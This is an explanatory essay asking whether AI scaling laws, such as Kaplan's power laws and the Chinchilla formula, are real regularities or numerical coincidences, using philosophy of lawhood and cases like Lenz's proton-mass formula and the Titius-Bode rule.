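# Are AI scaling laws genuine regularities or numerical coincidences?

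## What scaling laws say

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's error to its size, the amount of data it was trained on, or the computation used to train it. Most of these formulas are power laws, and most describe language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers fit the formulas to small models and use them to predict the error of larger ones, which cost more to train. No agreed theory yet explains the shape of the formulas or the values of their constants, so some of the regularity may be accidental.

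### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, in text from outside its training set. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the right token typically gets a probability of e^(−2), about 14 percent.

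The formulas relate this loss to three quantities. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. C is compute, the total number of additions and multiplications. They are related by C ≈ 6ND, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive by counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass through the network. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did the full count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found the approximation accurate to within 10 percent. For a fixed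 amount of compute, doubling the size of a model therefore halves the number of tokens it can be trained on.

### Power laws and their exponents

A power law is a relation y = A·x^(−k). Multiplying x by a fixed factor divides y by a fixed factor, so if x is the number of parameters, going from one million to two million reduces y by the same proportion as going from one billion to two billion. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log A − k·log x, the equation of a straight line. On a chart where each step along either axis multiplies by ten, a power law is a straight line with slope −k, and the coefficient A sets its height.

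Measured loss follows such a line only over part of its range. *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023) describes three regions: a start near random guessing, a power-law middle, and a plateau. The plateau exists because language is not fully predictable. Several words can often follow a given sentence, and a larger model or more data cannot remove that uncertainty. The loss that remains with unlimited model size and data is the irreducible loss, which researchers write as a constant E added to the power law. When E is not zero, the total loss L bends away from the straight line, and only the excess, L − E, stays on it.

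### The two founding laws

Power laws in machine learning are older than large language models. Michele Banko and Eric Brill reported one in 2001 for a program that chose between easily confused words, as Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) recount in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, a survey of fitting methods. Villalobos dates the modern study of these laws to Hestness and colleagues, who in 2017 found power laws in data size across several fields. He also notes that earlier theory often predicted a data exponent of 1 or 1/2, but the measured exponents were usually smaller.

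Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, made the subject famous. They trained models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text, and fitted a separate law for each quantity on the assumption that the other two were not holding the model back:

| Quantity | Fitted law | Exponent | Effect of doubling it | Factor needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
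| Parameters | L = (8.8×10^13 / N)^0.076 | 0.076 | −5% | about 9,000 |
| Training tokens | L = (5.4×10^13 / D)^0.095 | 0.095 | −6% | about 1,500 |
| Compute | L = (3.1×10^8 / C)^0.050 | 0.050 | −3% | about 1,000,000 |

Compute here is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64×10^19 operations. The large constants in the brackets depend on how text is split into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues say they have no fundamental meaning. If these laws reflect something general about learning, it is in the exponents.

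The last column follows from the exponents alone. For compute, the factor r that halves the loss satisfies r^(−0.05) = 1/2, so r = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or 1,048,576. Even a 10 percent cut in loss takes about eight times the compute. The result is very sensitive to small changes in the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.057 instead of 0.050 when they kept the batch size (the amount of text per training step) fixed, which lowers the factor for halving the loss to about 190,000.

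Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted one formula to size and data together. It usually goes by the name of the model they then built with its help, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the irreducible loss. The N term is the penalty for a network too small to represent all the patterns in language, and the D term is the penalty for training it on too little text. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already proposed the same sum of terms in 2020. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula to a partial reconstruction of the data and questioned the published constants.

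Putting two real models into the formula shows how it works. Gopher was DeepMind's earlier large model, and Chinchilla had roughly the same compute budget:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
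| Loss from the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's size bought it very little, because nearly all of its avoidable loss came from a shortage of text.

The exponents 0.34 and 0.28 are not directly comparable to Kaplan's much smaller 0.076 and 0.095, because they describe a different quantity. Kaplan's laws contain no irreducible loss, so their exponents apply to the whole of L, while Hoffmann's apply only to the part above 1.69. With the best split of compute between model size and data, Hoffmann's excess loss falls with a compute exponent of αβ/(α+β), about 0.15, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute. No amount of compute can halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94, since 0.97 is below the floor of 1.69. The factor of a million is correct for a curve without a floor, but Kaplan and colleagues themselves expected their curve to level off eventually.

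### What people decide with them

A developer can usually train a model of the largest size only once, so it has to choose N and D using smaller runs. Kaplan's fits implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. The fits favored model size even though the data exponent exceeds the parameter exponent because, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on 270 to 300 billion tokens each.

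Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They disagreed with earlier work largely because their method differed. Their fits implied that a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters would achieve the lowest loss for Gopher's compute budget. They tested this with Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size and much cheaper to run. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 percent. The formula predicts that the two models' losses differ by only 3 percent, so small differences in loss can matter a good deal to users. However, the evidence at full scale was thin because Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable large runs.

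Researchers also use these curves to choose optimizers, datasets and architectures, according to Choshen, Zhang and Andreas in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes using them to forecast the loss of a large run before committing compute to it. It is harder to tell from outside how heavily the leading companies depend on them today. Li and colleagues write that modern models "rely heavily" on scaling laws for crucial training decisions, and the blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) calls the idea that bigger is better the foundation of the entire industry. Another researcher's post, *scaling laws*, says more cautiously that the laws have "supposedly" become important to the big laboratories' planning.

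The Chinchilla rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget, though people sometimes apply it more broadly. A company that expects millions of users also pays for every answer, so it has reason to train a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) therefore weighs reductions in loss against the combined cost of training and inference (running the finished model).

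### Four doubts behind the word "coincidence"

Someone who calls a scaling law a coincidence may mean that a number matches by luck, that the curve would fit any smooth trend, that the pattern holds only under conditions nobody noticed, or that the pattern is real but explains nothing. Evidence that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others.

The charge of coincidence applies to particular numbers, such as the popular rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, which is Chinchilla's own ratio. In Hoffmann's formula, the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it stays constant only if α equals β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) identifies the near-equality of the two as an empirical finding, and the formula does not require it. With the published values of 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio rises by about a quarter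 for every tenfold increase in compute. The rule of 20 may therefore be fairly accurate for one range of compute budgets without being a constant.

A more tempting match involves the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that, when extended far enough, their compute law predicts a lower loss than their data law allows. The two laws cross at about 1.7 nats per token, which they conjectured might be a rough estimate of the true unpredictability of language. Two years later Hoffmann's fit gave E = 1.69. This agreement is closer than such estimates could be expected to give, even if both were measuring something real. The two teams used different text and different tokenizers, and a change of tokenizer alone rescales the loss. Kaplan and colleagues also warned that the position of the crossing was uncertain by a factor of ten either way. Under their compute law, a tenfold shift in compute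 would by itself move 1.7 to 1.5 or 1.9.

The complaint about smooth curves applies to the whole formula, because loss falls steadily as models grow and a formula with five adjustable constants can fit many steady declines. Kaplan and colleagues chose their own joint formula for N and D partly on principle, but called its good fit to the data "the most important justification" for it. A good fit is weak support if rival curves would fit as well. Forecasts beyond the fitted range are a better test, and the Chinchilla formula's record on them is mixed. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes Hoffmann's full dataset well, but that when it was fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones got worse as the gap in compute widened. *Skaling* (2026) reports a systematic pattern in the formula's errors, which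 one would expect if size and data interact and the formula omits the interaction. Together, the results suggest that this particular sum of terms only approximates a real decline in loss, and becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated.

A scaling law can be entirely correct for the experiments behind it and still depend on hidden conditions. The Chinchilla formula assumes that the model sees each piece of text once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* points out, but good text is scarce enough that developers now repeat it. The formula also assumes that additional data will be as good as the data already used. It has no term for batch size, but *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) adds one. Some kinds of model may have no clear scaling law. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) mentions image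 classifiers whose performance can level off as data or size increases.

Apparent differences between datasets may partly reflect the fitting method. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann's results favour 40 billion parameters on one body of text and 73 billion on another, called C4. But those two figures come from different fitting methods, and Hoffmann's methods gave results ranging from 40 to 70 billion on a single body of text. The exponent for how model size should grow with compute was similar across datasets, at 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on computer code.

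Researchers disagree about how much the conditions matter. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that the laws do not always carry over to other architectures and training strategies. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, is more impressed by how well they carry over. Lu treats the compute in a scaling law as an abstract measure of work, "logical compute", which leaves out how a given system does the work. That would explain why the laws keep the same form when techniques change. It also means that anyone using a law to estimate a cost has to account for those details.

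Finally, a pattern can pass every statistical test and still lack an explanation. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without referring to its molecules. The gas law follows from a theory of molecules, but they had no such theory for their own laws, and they called the scaling with model size and compute "especially mysterious". Hoffmann and colleagues had a partial explanation. Standard learning theory gave them a reason to split the loss into three terms, and for simple networks and training methods it suggested exponents of about 1/2, but their fitted exponents were 0.34 and 0.28. In 2026, *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of open problems, still lists as open questions which properties of data, task or architecture produce power laws, and under what conditions those laws break down.

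A developer who wants to forecast the performance of a model ten times larger than the last one may not need to know whether scaling laws are genuine regularities or coincidences. The question matters more for longer extrapolations because, as Kaplan and colleagues conceded, without a theory it is difficult to know when the laws can be trusted.

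## What separates a law from an accidental pattern

To extrapolate a scaling law is to make a claim about a model that nobody has trained. Philosophers of science have long asked which true generalizations support claims of that kind, and they often start from a pair of sentences:

- No solid gold sphere is a mile wide.
- No uranium-235 sphere is a mile wide.

As far as anyone knows, no ball of gold anywhere is a mile wide, and neither is any ball of uranium-235. The claim about gold is true by accident. Such a ball would weigh about 42 billion tonnes and nobody has collected that much gold, but no principle of physics rules it out. The claim about uranium has to be true, given the physics of our universe, because a ball of uranium-235 passes its critical mass long before it is a mile wide, and a nuclear chain reaction then blows it apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of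 Nature* introduces the subject with a version of these two claims.

Suppose someone tries to build each ball. A survey of existing gold spheres only lists what people and nature have happened to make, so it gives no reason to expect the gold project to fail. The uranium project will fail because the reason no such ball exists today would also prevent anyone from building one. A law supports claims about untried cases because whatever makes it hold in the observed cases also applies to the others. The philosopher Marc Lange builds on this idea by calling a set of truths stable if all of them would remain true under any supposition consistent with the set. "Everyone in this room is sitting" fails his test because people would stand up if somebody shouted "Fire!".

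How widely a generalization applies doesn't determine whether it is a law. The sentence about gold covers the entire universe but is only accidentally true, while Galileo's law of free fall, with its acceleration of 9.8 meters per second squared, applies only on Earth. So a scaling law that holds for only one type of neural network could still be lawlike.

### What makes something a coincidence

Philosophers often define a coincidence as a set of facts that occur together but have no common explanation. Seen from Earth, the Sun and the Moon are almost the same size, each about half a degree across. Astronomers can explain the size and distance of each, but no common explanation accounts for the match.

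A match that looks like a coincidence can turn out to have an explanation. The number e^(π√163), for example, is within a trillionth of a whole number because of a special property of 163 in algebra. Calling a match a coincidence is therefore partly a claim that no undiscovered explanation exists.

A pattern can be more than a coincidence and still not be a law. The philosopher John Carroll points out that there may be no gold spheres more than 1,000 miles wide because the universe contains so little gold. That would explain the pattern, but the explanation depends on how much gold there happened to be. The same could be true of scaling laws. If two laboratories report the same data exponent, the reason might be a deep property of language, or it might be that both teams trained on the same web pages and used the same fitting code. Either would explain the agreement, but only the deep property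 would give much reason to expect the same exponent from new text.

### Which patterns can be projected

Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that only lawlike statements gain support from their instances. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but learning that one man in a room is a third son gives no reason to think that the other men are.

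The philosopher Fred Dretske's example of ten fair coin flips seems at first to contradict Goodman. Before the first flip, the probability that all ten will land heads is 1 in 1,024. After nine heads, it is 1 in 2. The evidence has raised the probability of the generalization about 500-fold, yet the tenth flip is exactly as uncertain as before. Goodman's defenders usually reply that the nine flips only used up nine of the ten opportunities for the generalization to fail. A close fit to existing training runs can support a scaling law in the same limited way. The curve passes near those runs partly because a researcher chose its constants to fit them, and that alone is no evidence about the next run.

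Goodman's best-known example is the color "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. A grue-like rival to the Chinchilla scaling formula is easy to build. The formula's constants come from models of up to 16 billion parameters, and the rival is identical up to that size and flat beyond it. All the runs used to fit the formula fit both versions equally well. For a model of 70 billion parameters, limited size adds 0.083 nats to the loss under the original and 0.138 under the rival. The difference is almost as large as the gap in loss that the original formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla.

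Goodman's answer was to prefer descriptions with a longer history of use in prediction, which he called entrenched. Entrenchment rules out the rival with the artificial kink, since scientists have used power laws to make predictions for centuries. It helps much less with the choice researchers face between a power law that falls toward zero and one that levels off at an irreducible loss, because both forms are familiar. The two diverge at large scale.

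Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter also attack the link between lawfulness and support. They imagine a room of 100 men in which the first 50 to answer all say they are third sons. It would be reasonable to expect the next man to be a third son too, perhaps because someone had invited only third sons, even though no law is involved. Similarly, a laboratory's next model might fit the curve because the laboratory kept to its usual recipe. A successful forecast is good evidence that something connects the cases, but it doesn't show what the connection is or how far it extends.

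### Simplicity and strength

David Lewis defined laws as the generalizations that belong to the true system with the best balance of strength and simplicity. A system here is a set of axioms and their consequences. It is strong if it implies a great deal and simple if its axioms are few and short. A list of every truth is as strong as possible but not simple, while the single axiom 2 + 2 = 4 is very simple but implies little about the world. The sentence about uranium plausibly follows from quantum theory together with facts about uranium, so it needs no additional axiom. The sentence about gold would need its own axiom and would add almost no information.

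Within its own small field, a scaling law does well by this standard, since five constants summarize more than 400 of Hoffmann's training runs. But Lewis's systems contain only truths, and the Chinchilla formula is an approximation, so it could enter the best system only in a corrected form. The standard is also incomplete until someone specifies how to measure simplicity, strength and the balance between them, as Sider observes in *Accept no substitutes*. It also isn't a method for judging a fit. John Roberts objects that scientists have no practice of trading simplicity against strength among systems they already take to be true. When they fit curves, they trade simplicity against closeness to the data to find out what is true.

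Another objection to Lewis's theory is that it may count some accidental patterns as laws. The planets of the solar system orbit in nearly the same plane. Adding that fact to a system would make it much stronger without making it much less simple, but the fact merely reflects how the solar system began. The exponents of scaling laws may also depend on particular circumstances. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe a leading hypothesis that scaling laws reflect the statistical structure of the training data. If that is right, a formula could summarize every model trained on today's web text, yet its exponent could change if the text did. The hypothesis would also give researchers reason to look for a theory that predicts the exponent from the statistics of a text. With such a theory, the exponent would follow from something more general,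 as the limit on uranium spheres does.

### Surviving an intervention

James Woodward's account is the most useful for someone who has to act on a formula. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), Woodward argues that a generalization can explain something only if it is invariant, meaning that it would still hold under at least some interventions on its own variables. An intervention on X is an idealized experiment that changes X, affects Y only through X, and is not correlated with Y's other causes.

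The relevant test is whether a pattern holds when someone changes one of the things it relates. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm because low air pressure causes both. Woodward imagines someone nailing the needle at positions chosen by a random number generator. The correlation then disappears, because moving the needle has no effect on storms. It is much easier for a pattern to hold under unrelated changes. "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes" would stay true wherever Mars was that day, but it fails the relevant test because putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime.

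Researchers can test scaling laws by experiment because they choose a model's size (N) and how much data it trains on (D). If they vary N or D and loss changes as the formula predicts, the relation is invariant over at least that range. However, the test requires that nothing else affecting loss is changed or left poorly tuned. Lavie and colleagues explain that settings tuned on a small model, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), may not suit a larger one. If a researcher enlarges the network and keeps the old learning rate, the change in loss may reflect both the added size and the unsuitable learning rate. Comparisons between models released by different companies are weaker evidence still. Larger models are often newer and may have better training data, so some of the improvement that appears to come from size could have other causes.

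Relations that pass Woodward's test can still differ in how invariant they are. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 imagined testing a car on a flat, dry road. The tests could yield a very accurate relation between the gas pedal's position and the car's top speed. Pressing the pedal does change the speed, so the relation passes Woodward's test and is good enough for driving. But a hill, a headwind or dirty spark plugs would disrupt it, while the principles of engineering and thermodynamics that govern the engine would still hold. A scaling law with no theory behind it is like the pedal relation. It can guide decisions under the conditions of the test, but the mechanism remains unknown, which makes it hard to predict what might disrupt the law.

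Two generalizations are easy to compare when one holds in every condition where the other does, and in additional ones. The van der Waals equation holds wherever the ideal gas law does, and also in some conditions where attraction between molecules makes the ideal gas law fail. In other cases, the ranking depends on which changes matter in the field. Economists want their principles to hold when prices and information change, but are not concerned that brain surgery would make them fail. For scaling laws, the changes that matter most are those developers make: larger networks, different text, new architectures and new training methods.

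According to Lavie and colleagues, a scaling law's exponent can depend on how researchers preprocess the data and on whether the network develops its own internal features during training or stays close to its random starting state. The power-law form might still hold after a change that alters the exponent, so the form and the exponent need separate tests.

Woodward separates a relationship's invariance, meaning whether it holds under changes to its variables, from its scope, meaning how many systems it covers. A changed exponent therefore need not make a scaling law accidental. Under Hooke's law, a spring's force is proportional to how far it is stretched, with a different constant for each type of spring. The version for one type covers few objects, yet it may hold however anyone stretches them. A scaling law fitted to one architecture and one body of text could be equally dependable within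 its narrow domain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim, that loss follows a predictable power law within an architectural family.

### Laws with conditions attached

Many useful generalizations fail outside certain conditions. A heated metal bar expands by k·L₀·T, where L₀ is its original length, T is the rise in temperature and k is a constant for the metal. This fails if someone is hammering on both ends. Greater demand with a fixed supply raises prices, but not the price of gasoline where the government controls it. Adding "other things being equal" would cover these exceptions, but Lange raises the danger that the law would then mean only that the bar fits the formula except when it does not.

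John Earman and John Roberts reply that the law of expansion needs only one proviso, that no external stress acts on the bar. An engineer can check for stress without first measuring the expansion, so a measurement could still show that the law is false. Scaling laws can meet the same standard. Kaplan's law for parameters assumes that data and compute are not limiting the model, and Hoffmann's formula assumes that the model sees each text once. A researcher can check both conditions before seeing the result. But "the law holds if training goes well" cannot be tested if the only sign of bad training is a loss above the curve. Someone who relies on a scaling law should ask for its conditions in advance, because people can always find something unusual about a run after a forecast fails.

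### Can a fitted curve be a law?

Some people object that none of this matters, because a fitted curve is never a law. *Can bigger-is-better ‘scaling laws’ keep AI improving forever?* calls scaling laws "rules of thumb" that come from drawing lines on charts. Lavie and colleagues put the word "laws" in quotation marks and contrast these formulas with physical laws, which centuries of precise experiments support. They add that the power-law form may itself be an artifact of considering too few alternatives when fitting the data.

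*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists laws from Kepler, Snell, Boyle, Hooke, Ohm and others that began as empirical regularities and were explained only later. Balmer's formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen has the same history. These cases show that a fitted curve can become a law, but they are poor evidence that a particular curve will, because a list of famous laws leaves out the fitted formulas that never became laws.

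Woodward's reply is stronger. He rejects the assumption that every generalization is either a law or an accident. He proposes instead a threshold of invariance, above which generalizations can be more or less invariant. He also uses the word "law" mainly for physics and chemistry and sees little reason to extend it. Someone who follows his usage can agree that scaling laws are not laws and still rely on them within the range that experiments have covered. On this view, the objection is correct about the word "law" but doesn't settle how far to trust the formula.

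### Five grades of regularity

If lawfulness has degrees, a reader needs to know which degree a new formula has reached. The accounts above suggest five grades. The lowest is coincidence. The second is a curve that fits old cases, and the third is a regularity that also holds in new cases, as Dretske's coin illustrates. The fourth is a regularity that people can use as well as observe, a distinction that comes from Woodward's barometer. The fifth, drawn from Lewis's treatment of uranium, is a generalization that follows from a broader theory.

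| Grade | Example | What it supports | Check that moves a claim up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance match | The Sun and Moon look equally large | Nothing beyond the match | Count how many formulas of similar complexity would have matched as closely |
| In-sample fit | A curve through one laboratory's training runs | A summary of those runs | Compare rival curves, measure the uncertainty of the exponent, and see whether other teams find the same law in new runs |
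| Reproducible regularity | A falling barometer precedes a storm | Forecasts while conditions stay the same | Forecast the result of a deliberate change, such as a much larger model, and then make the change |
| Regularity stable under intervention | The gas pedal controls a car's speed | Decisions within the tested range | Derive the exponent from quantities measured independently |
| Explained regularity | No uranium-235 sphere is a mile wide | Claims about untried cases wherever the explanation applies | None |

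A regularity can be reproducible without being stable, which is easy to overlook because such a regularity can still forecast well, as a barometer does. The Phillips curve, an inverse relation between unemployment and inflation, held in many Western countries from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century. If the relation still held when governments acted on it, they could reduce unemployment by raising inflation. The economist Robert Lucas argued that this would not work for long, because workers and employers would come to expect the higher prices and unemployment would return to its earlier level. If he was right, governments could not use the relation to keep unemployment low, despite a century of consistent data. Patterns in AI progress over calendar time raise a similar problem, which Karl Popper addressed by distinguishing laws from trends.

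A held-out prediction is a stronger test when a developer trains a model well outside the fitted range, because the developer is intervening on model size, the amount of data, or both. If the new model differs from the old ones only in scale, a successful prediction shows that the pattern holds under changes of scale, but changes of architecture or type of data remain untested. The fourth grade is therefore relative to particular changes, and any claim that a pattern meets it should specify them.

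An explanation also counts only if its inputs come from somewhere other than the scaling curve, because a theory with enough adjustable constants can reproduce almost any exponent after the fact. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the data exponent from measurements of text. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the preceding context gets longer. Their formula calculates the exponent from these two measurements, with no free parameters. They report a close match with language models trained on two text collections, TinyStories and WikiText. The derivation covers only cases where data is the limiting factor, so even if it succeeds completely, it doesn't explain the parameter exponent.

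One formula can contain claims of different grades. The Chinchilla formula implies that loss falls as models grow, that the excess loss follows power laws, that the parameter exponent is 0.34, and that a loss of 1.69 nats would remain with unlimited model size and data. Evidence for the first claim does not necessarily support the others. The agreement between Hoffmann's 1.69 and the 1.7 at which Kaplan's laws cross is a separate claim, and it starts at the bottom of the table no matter how well the rest of the formula performs.

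## Count how easily chance could produce the match

A match between two numbers means little until someone works out how often chance would produce one as close. Physicists use the word numerology for a simple formula that matches a measured number when nobody had an independent reason to expect that formula. Whether the charge sticks depends on how many formulas a person could have tried, how close the match is, and how many measured numbers there were to try them on. Together these give the number of matches to expect from chance alone:

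expected matches = T × n × 2ε

T is the number of measured quantities. ε is the miss as a fraction of the measured value, and it is doubled because a formula can be too high or too low. n is the number of formula values per unit of natural logarithm near the measured value. On a logarithmic scale, a formula that is 1 percent too high is equally far off whether the target is 5 or 5,000.

### Lenz's formula for the proton

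In 1951 *Physical Review* published a two-sentence note by Friedrich Lenz. The best measurement of the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's was then 1836.12 ± 0.05, and Lenz pointed out that 6π^5 is also 1836.12. He gave no reason why the ratio should involve π.

Judging the match requires deciding which other formulas would have looked just as neat. Suppose they are all the fractions p/q, with p and q whole numbers from 1 to 10, multiplied by a whole-number power of π from π^(−6) to π^6. The 100 pairs of p and q give only 63 different fractions, because some are equal (2/4 is 1/2), and multiplying these by the 13 powers of π gives 819 formulas. Their values run from about 0.0001 to 9,600, a span of 18.3 units of natural logarithm, so each unit contains about 45 formulas on average.

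The modern value of the ratio is 1836.1527, which 6π^5 misses by 0.0019 percent. Chance should produce a match this close 45 × 2 × 0.000019 = 0.0017 times per constant, so a searcher would need to try about 600 constants to expect one. The average of 45 overstates the chance of Lenz's match, because the values thin out toward the ends of the range. Near 1,836, only formulas with π^5 or π^6 are large enough, and about 25 of them lie in the surrounding unit. That lowers the expected number to 0.0009, or one match per 1,100 constants.

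By either figure the match is surprising for a single constant, but physics has many constants. Thirty precisely measured masses would give 435 ratios. If each had a 0.0017 chance of matching, the expected number of matches would be 0.7, and the chance of finding at least one would be slightly better than even. Nobody knows how many ratios and formulas Lenz tried, and people rarely publish the ones that fail.

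The choice of formulas matters even more. In *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*, Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda (2016) combined any three numbers chosen from the whole numbers 1 to 9 and five famous constants, including π and e, using two operations such as adding, multiplying or taking a power. That gives about 134,000 expressions, many with the same value. A random five-digit number of the form 1836.1 has a 1.2 percent chance of matching one of them on every digit. For three-digit numbers the chance is about 86 percent, so matching only three digits is no evidence for a formula. When they added a longer list of constants named after mathematicians, the chance of a five-digit match rose to 42 percent.

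The estimated chance of a match like Lenz's therefore runs from about 0.1 percent to 42 percent, depending on which formulas are on the list. The right list contains every formula whose match would have impressed the finder equally, including those the finder never tried.

Even with a reliable count, the probability that Lenz's match was an accident would also depend on how often constants of nature really do equal a short formula in π. If fewer than one in 600 do, a match that chance produces once in 600 tries is more likely to be an accident than a law.

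### What better measurement did to it

An exact formula should keep agreeing with measurements as they become more precise. The 1987 value below comes from *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology* by the statistician I. J. Good, the 2017 value from Dubé's letter to *Physics Today*, *A reminder of the powers of π* (2017), and the latest from the Particle Data Group's *Physical Constants* (2026).

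| Year | Measured ratio | Standard error | Gap from 6π^5 | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 1836.12 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 1987 | 1836.152701 | 0.000037 | 0.035 | about 930 |
| 2017 | 1836.15267389 | 0.00000017 | 0.035 | about 200,000 |
| 2026 | 1836.152673426 | 0.000000032 | 0.035 | about 1.1 million |

The measurement uncertainty has shrunk more than a million-fold since 1951, while the gap between the formula and the measured value has settled at 0.035. Dubé correctly wrote in 2017 that the coincidence still holds "to good approximation", but the formula matches no more digits than it did in 1951, as one would expect of an accident.

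Good found that one extra factor, built from another physical constant, brings the formula within one part in a million of the measured ratio. The adjusted formula still missed the 1987 value by 54 standard errors, and he could not decide how much the extra factor should count against it. Anyone who allows such adjustments has to add every possible adjusted formula to the list, which then grows very quickly.

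A formula with π^5 in it can also be a real law of physics. The formula for the heat radiated by a perfectly black object multiplies a combination of its temperature and three physical constants by 40.8026. Amir and colleagues point out that this number is 2π^5/15, and that Max Planck's theory of radiation explains why. The fraction 2/15 isn't among the 63 counted above, because its denominator is too large. The count can show that chance would rarely produce a match, but it can't provide an explanation or rule one out.

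### The planets, and what counts as chance

In 1766 Johann Titius published a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, and Johann Bode made it famous a few years later. In astronomical units, where the Earth's distance is 1, the rule is 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^m, with m = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. For Mercury, the second term is dropped, leaving 0.4. The rule fitted all six planets then known, but it also gave a distance of 2.8, between Mars and Jupiter, where no planet was known.

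Astronomers later found three bodies that provided a test of the rule. The last column below shows the chance that each would land at least as close to one of the rule's positions as it did, assuming it could have turned up anywhere on a logarithmic scale.

| Body | Found | Distance from the rule | Actual distance | Chance of landing as close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 6% |
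| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 | 4% |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 | 74% |

The probability of getting both early successes by chance is about 1 in 500, so an astronomer in 1801 had a fair case for believing the rule. That case failed when Neptune turned out not to be where the rule put it. Pluto, found in 1930 at 39.5 AU, lies close to the position the rule had assigned to Neptune, so a defender can save the rule by leaving Neptune out. But a rule is easier to match by chance if it may skip a planet, whether Neptune or any other.

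*Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (Hayes and Tremaine, 1997) describes how two statisticians disagreed about whether the Titius-Bode rule for planetary distances could be a coincidence. In 1969 Good compared the rule with planets scattered at random on a logarithmic scale. He left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, reduced his result by a factor of 5 to compensate, and concluded that the evidence favored a real law by between 300 and 700 to 1. Bradley Efron objected in 1971 that Good's alternative was too easy to beat. The gaps between neighboring planets grow with distance from the Sun, except between Neptune and Pluto, so Efron compared the rule with random systems whose gaps always grow. In that comparison, the evidence favored the rule by only 8 to 5.

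Hayes and Tremaine thought that Efron had overcorrected by requiring the gaps to grow, because no physical principle requires this. Only 0.4 percent of the unrestricted random systems in their simulations had growing gaps, so his comparison already assumed much of the regularity it was meant to test. They used a physical restriction instead, since planets that come too close disturb each other's orbits and the system doesn't last. They generated thousands of random nine-planet systems, discarded those whose planets were too close together, and fitted a general version of the rule, a + b·c^i, to the rest.

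With strict spacing requirements, the surviving random systems fitted about as well as the real one. This is because if each planet keeps clear a zone that extends a fraction V of its distance from the star on either side, then tightly packed neighboring planets have distances in the ratio (1 + V)/(1 − V). V = 1/3 gives exactly the doubling in Titius's rule, and looser packing gives an approximate version of the same pattern.

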